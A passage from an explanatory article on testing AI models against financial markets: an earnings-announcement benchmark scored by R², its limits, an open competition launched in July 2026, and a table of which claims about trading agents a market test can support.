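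That single quarter provides far more evidence than a quarter of trading would. If the announcements were independent, an R² of 17% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the improvement over 8% would be far too large to be due to chance. Announcements in the same industry or on the same day are related, which makes the true standard error larger, but the improvement would probably still be convincing. It would be much harder to tell whether a system at 19% was better than one at 17%.

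Competition from other traders affects this benchmark less than it affects a trading test, because the benchmark measures how well the model explains a price move after unexpected company news. Traders can compete away the profit from the market's slow reaction to such news, but the price still has to move.

A market benchmark also helps to show what a model gets out of a text. When Koijen and Levy replaced the full transcripts of earnings calls with summaries about 28 times shorter, R² hardly changed, going from 11–16% to 11–15%, so the summaries kept most of the useful information. Some models did better than others in certain industries, which suggests that combining several models could help.

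The benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone could profit from the predictions. Much of the price move may be over by the time a model has processed the announcement. Predictions are also scored against the market's reaction, which may be wrong. A model that correctly identified an overreaction by investors would lose points, even though it could make money in trading.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because nobody knows how much of the price reaction a perfect reader could explain. Some of the reaction may have nothing to do with the announcement. Koijen and Levy expect, on economic grounds, that a perfect reader could explain far more than 8%, but they can't observe the limit directly.

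In July 2026 the organisers opened the benchmark to outside entrants as a competition called Explaining Markets, with Optiver as a partner. Within a week, more than 200 people had joined and over 40 systems were making predictions. With so many entrants, the organisers would need to check whether the winner's lead lasts into the next earnings season.

### Which claims a market test can support

| Claim | Can a market test support it? | What it takes, or why not |
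|---|---|---|
| This agent made or lost a given amount in this market and period | Yes | A complete record of orders, fills and costs |
| This agent broke its own rules or misused its tools | Yes | A log of its plans and actions |
| This agent earned less than a simple rule over the same period | Yes | Running a rule chosen in advance on the same dates |
| This agent has skill beyond market exposure and luck | With added measures | Alpha over many independent outcomes, corrected for the number of attempts |
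| This model forecasts better than the market | With added measures | Scoring its probabilities against the price, separately from its bets |
| This model is a better trader than that one | With added measures | The same days and data, repeated runs, several periods and more than one harness |
| New models trade better than last year's | With added measures | Running older models again alongside them |
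| This agent is ready to manage real money | With added measures | A long record after the training cutoff, with real fills and limits on losses |
| This model is weak because it made no profit | No | Accurate prices could produce the same result |
| The most profitable model is the most capable overall | No | Profit also depends on risk, data, speed and the harness |
| A model that can't beat the market can't do other difficult work | No | The market rewards only what other traders have missed |
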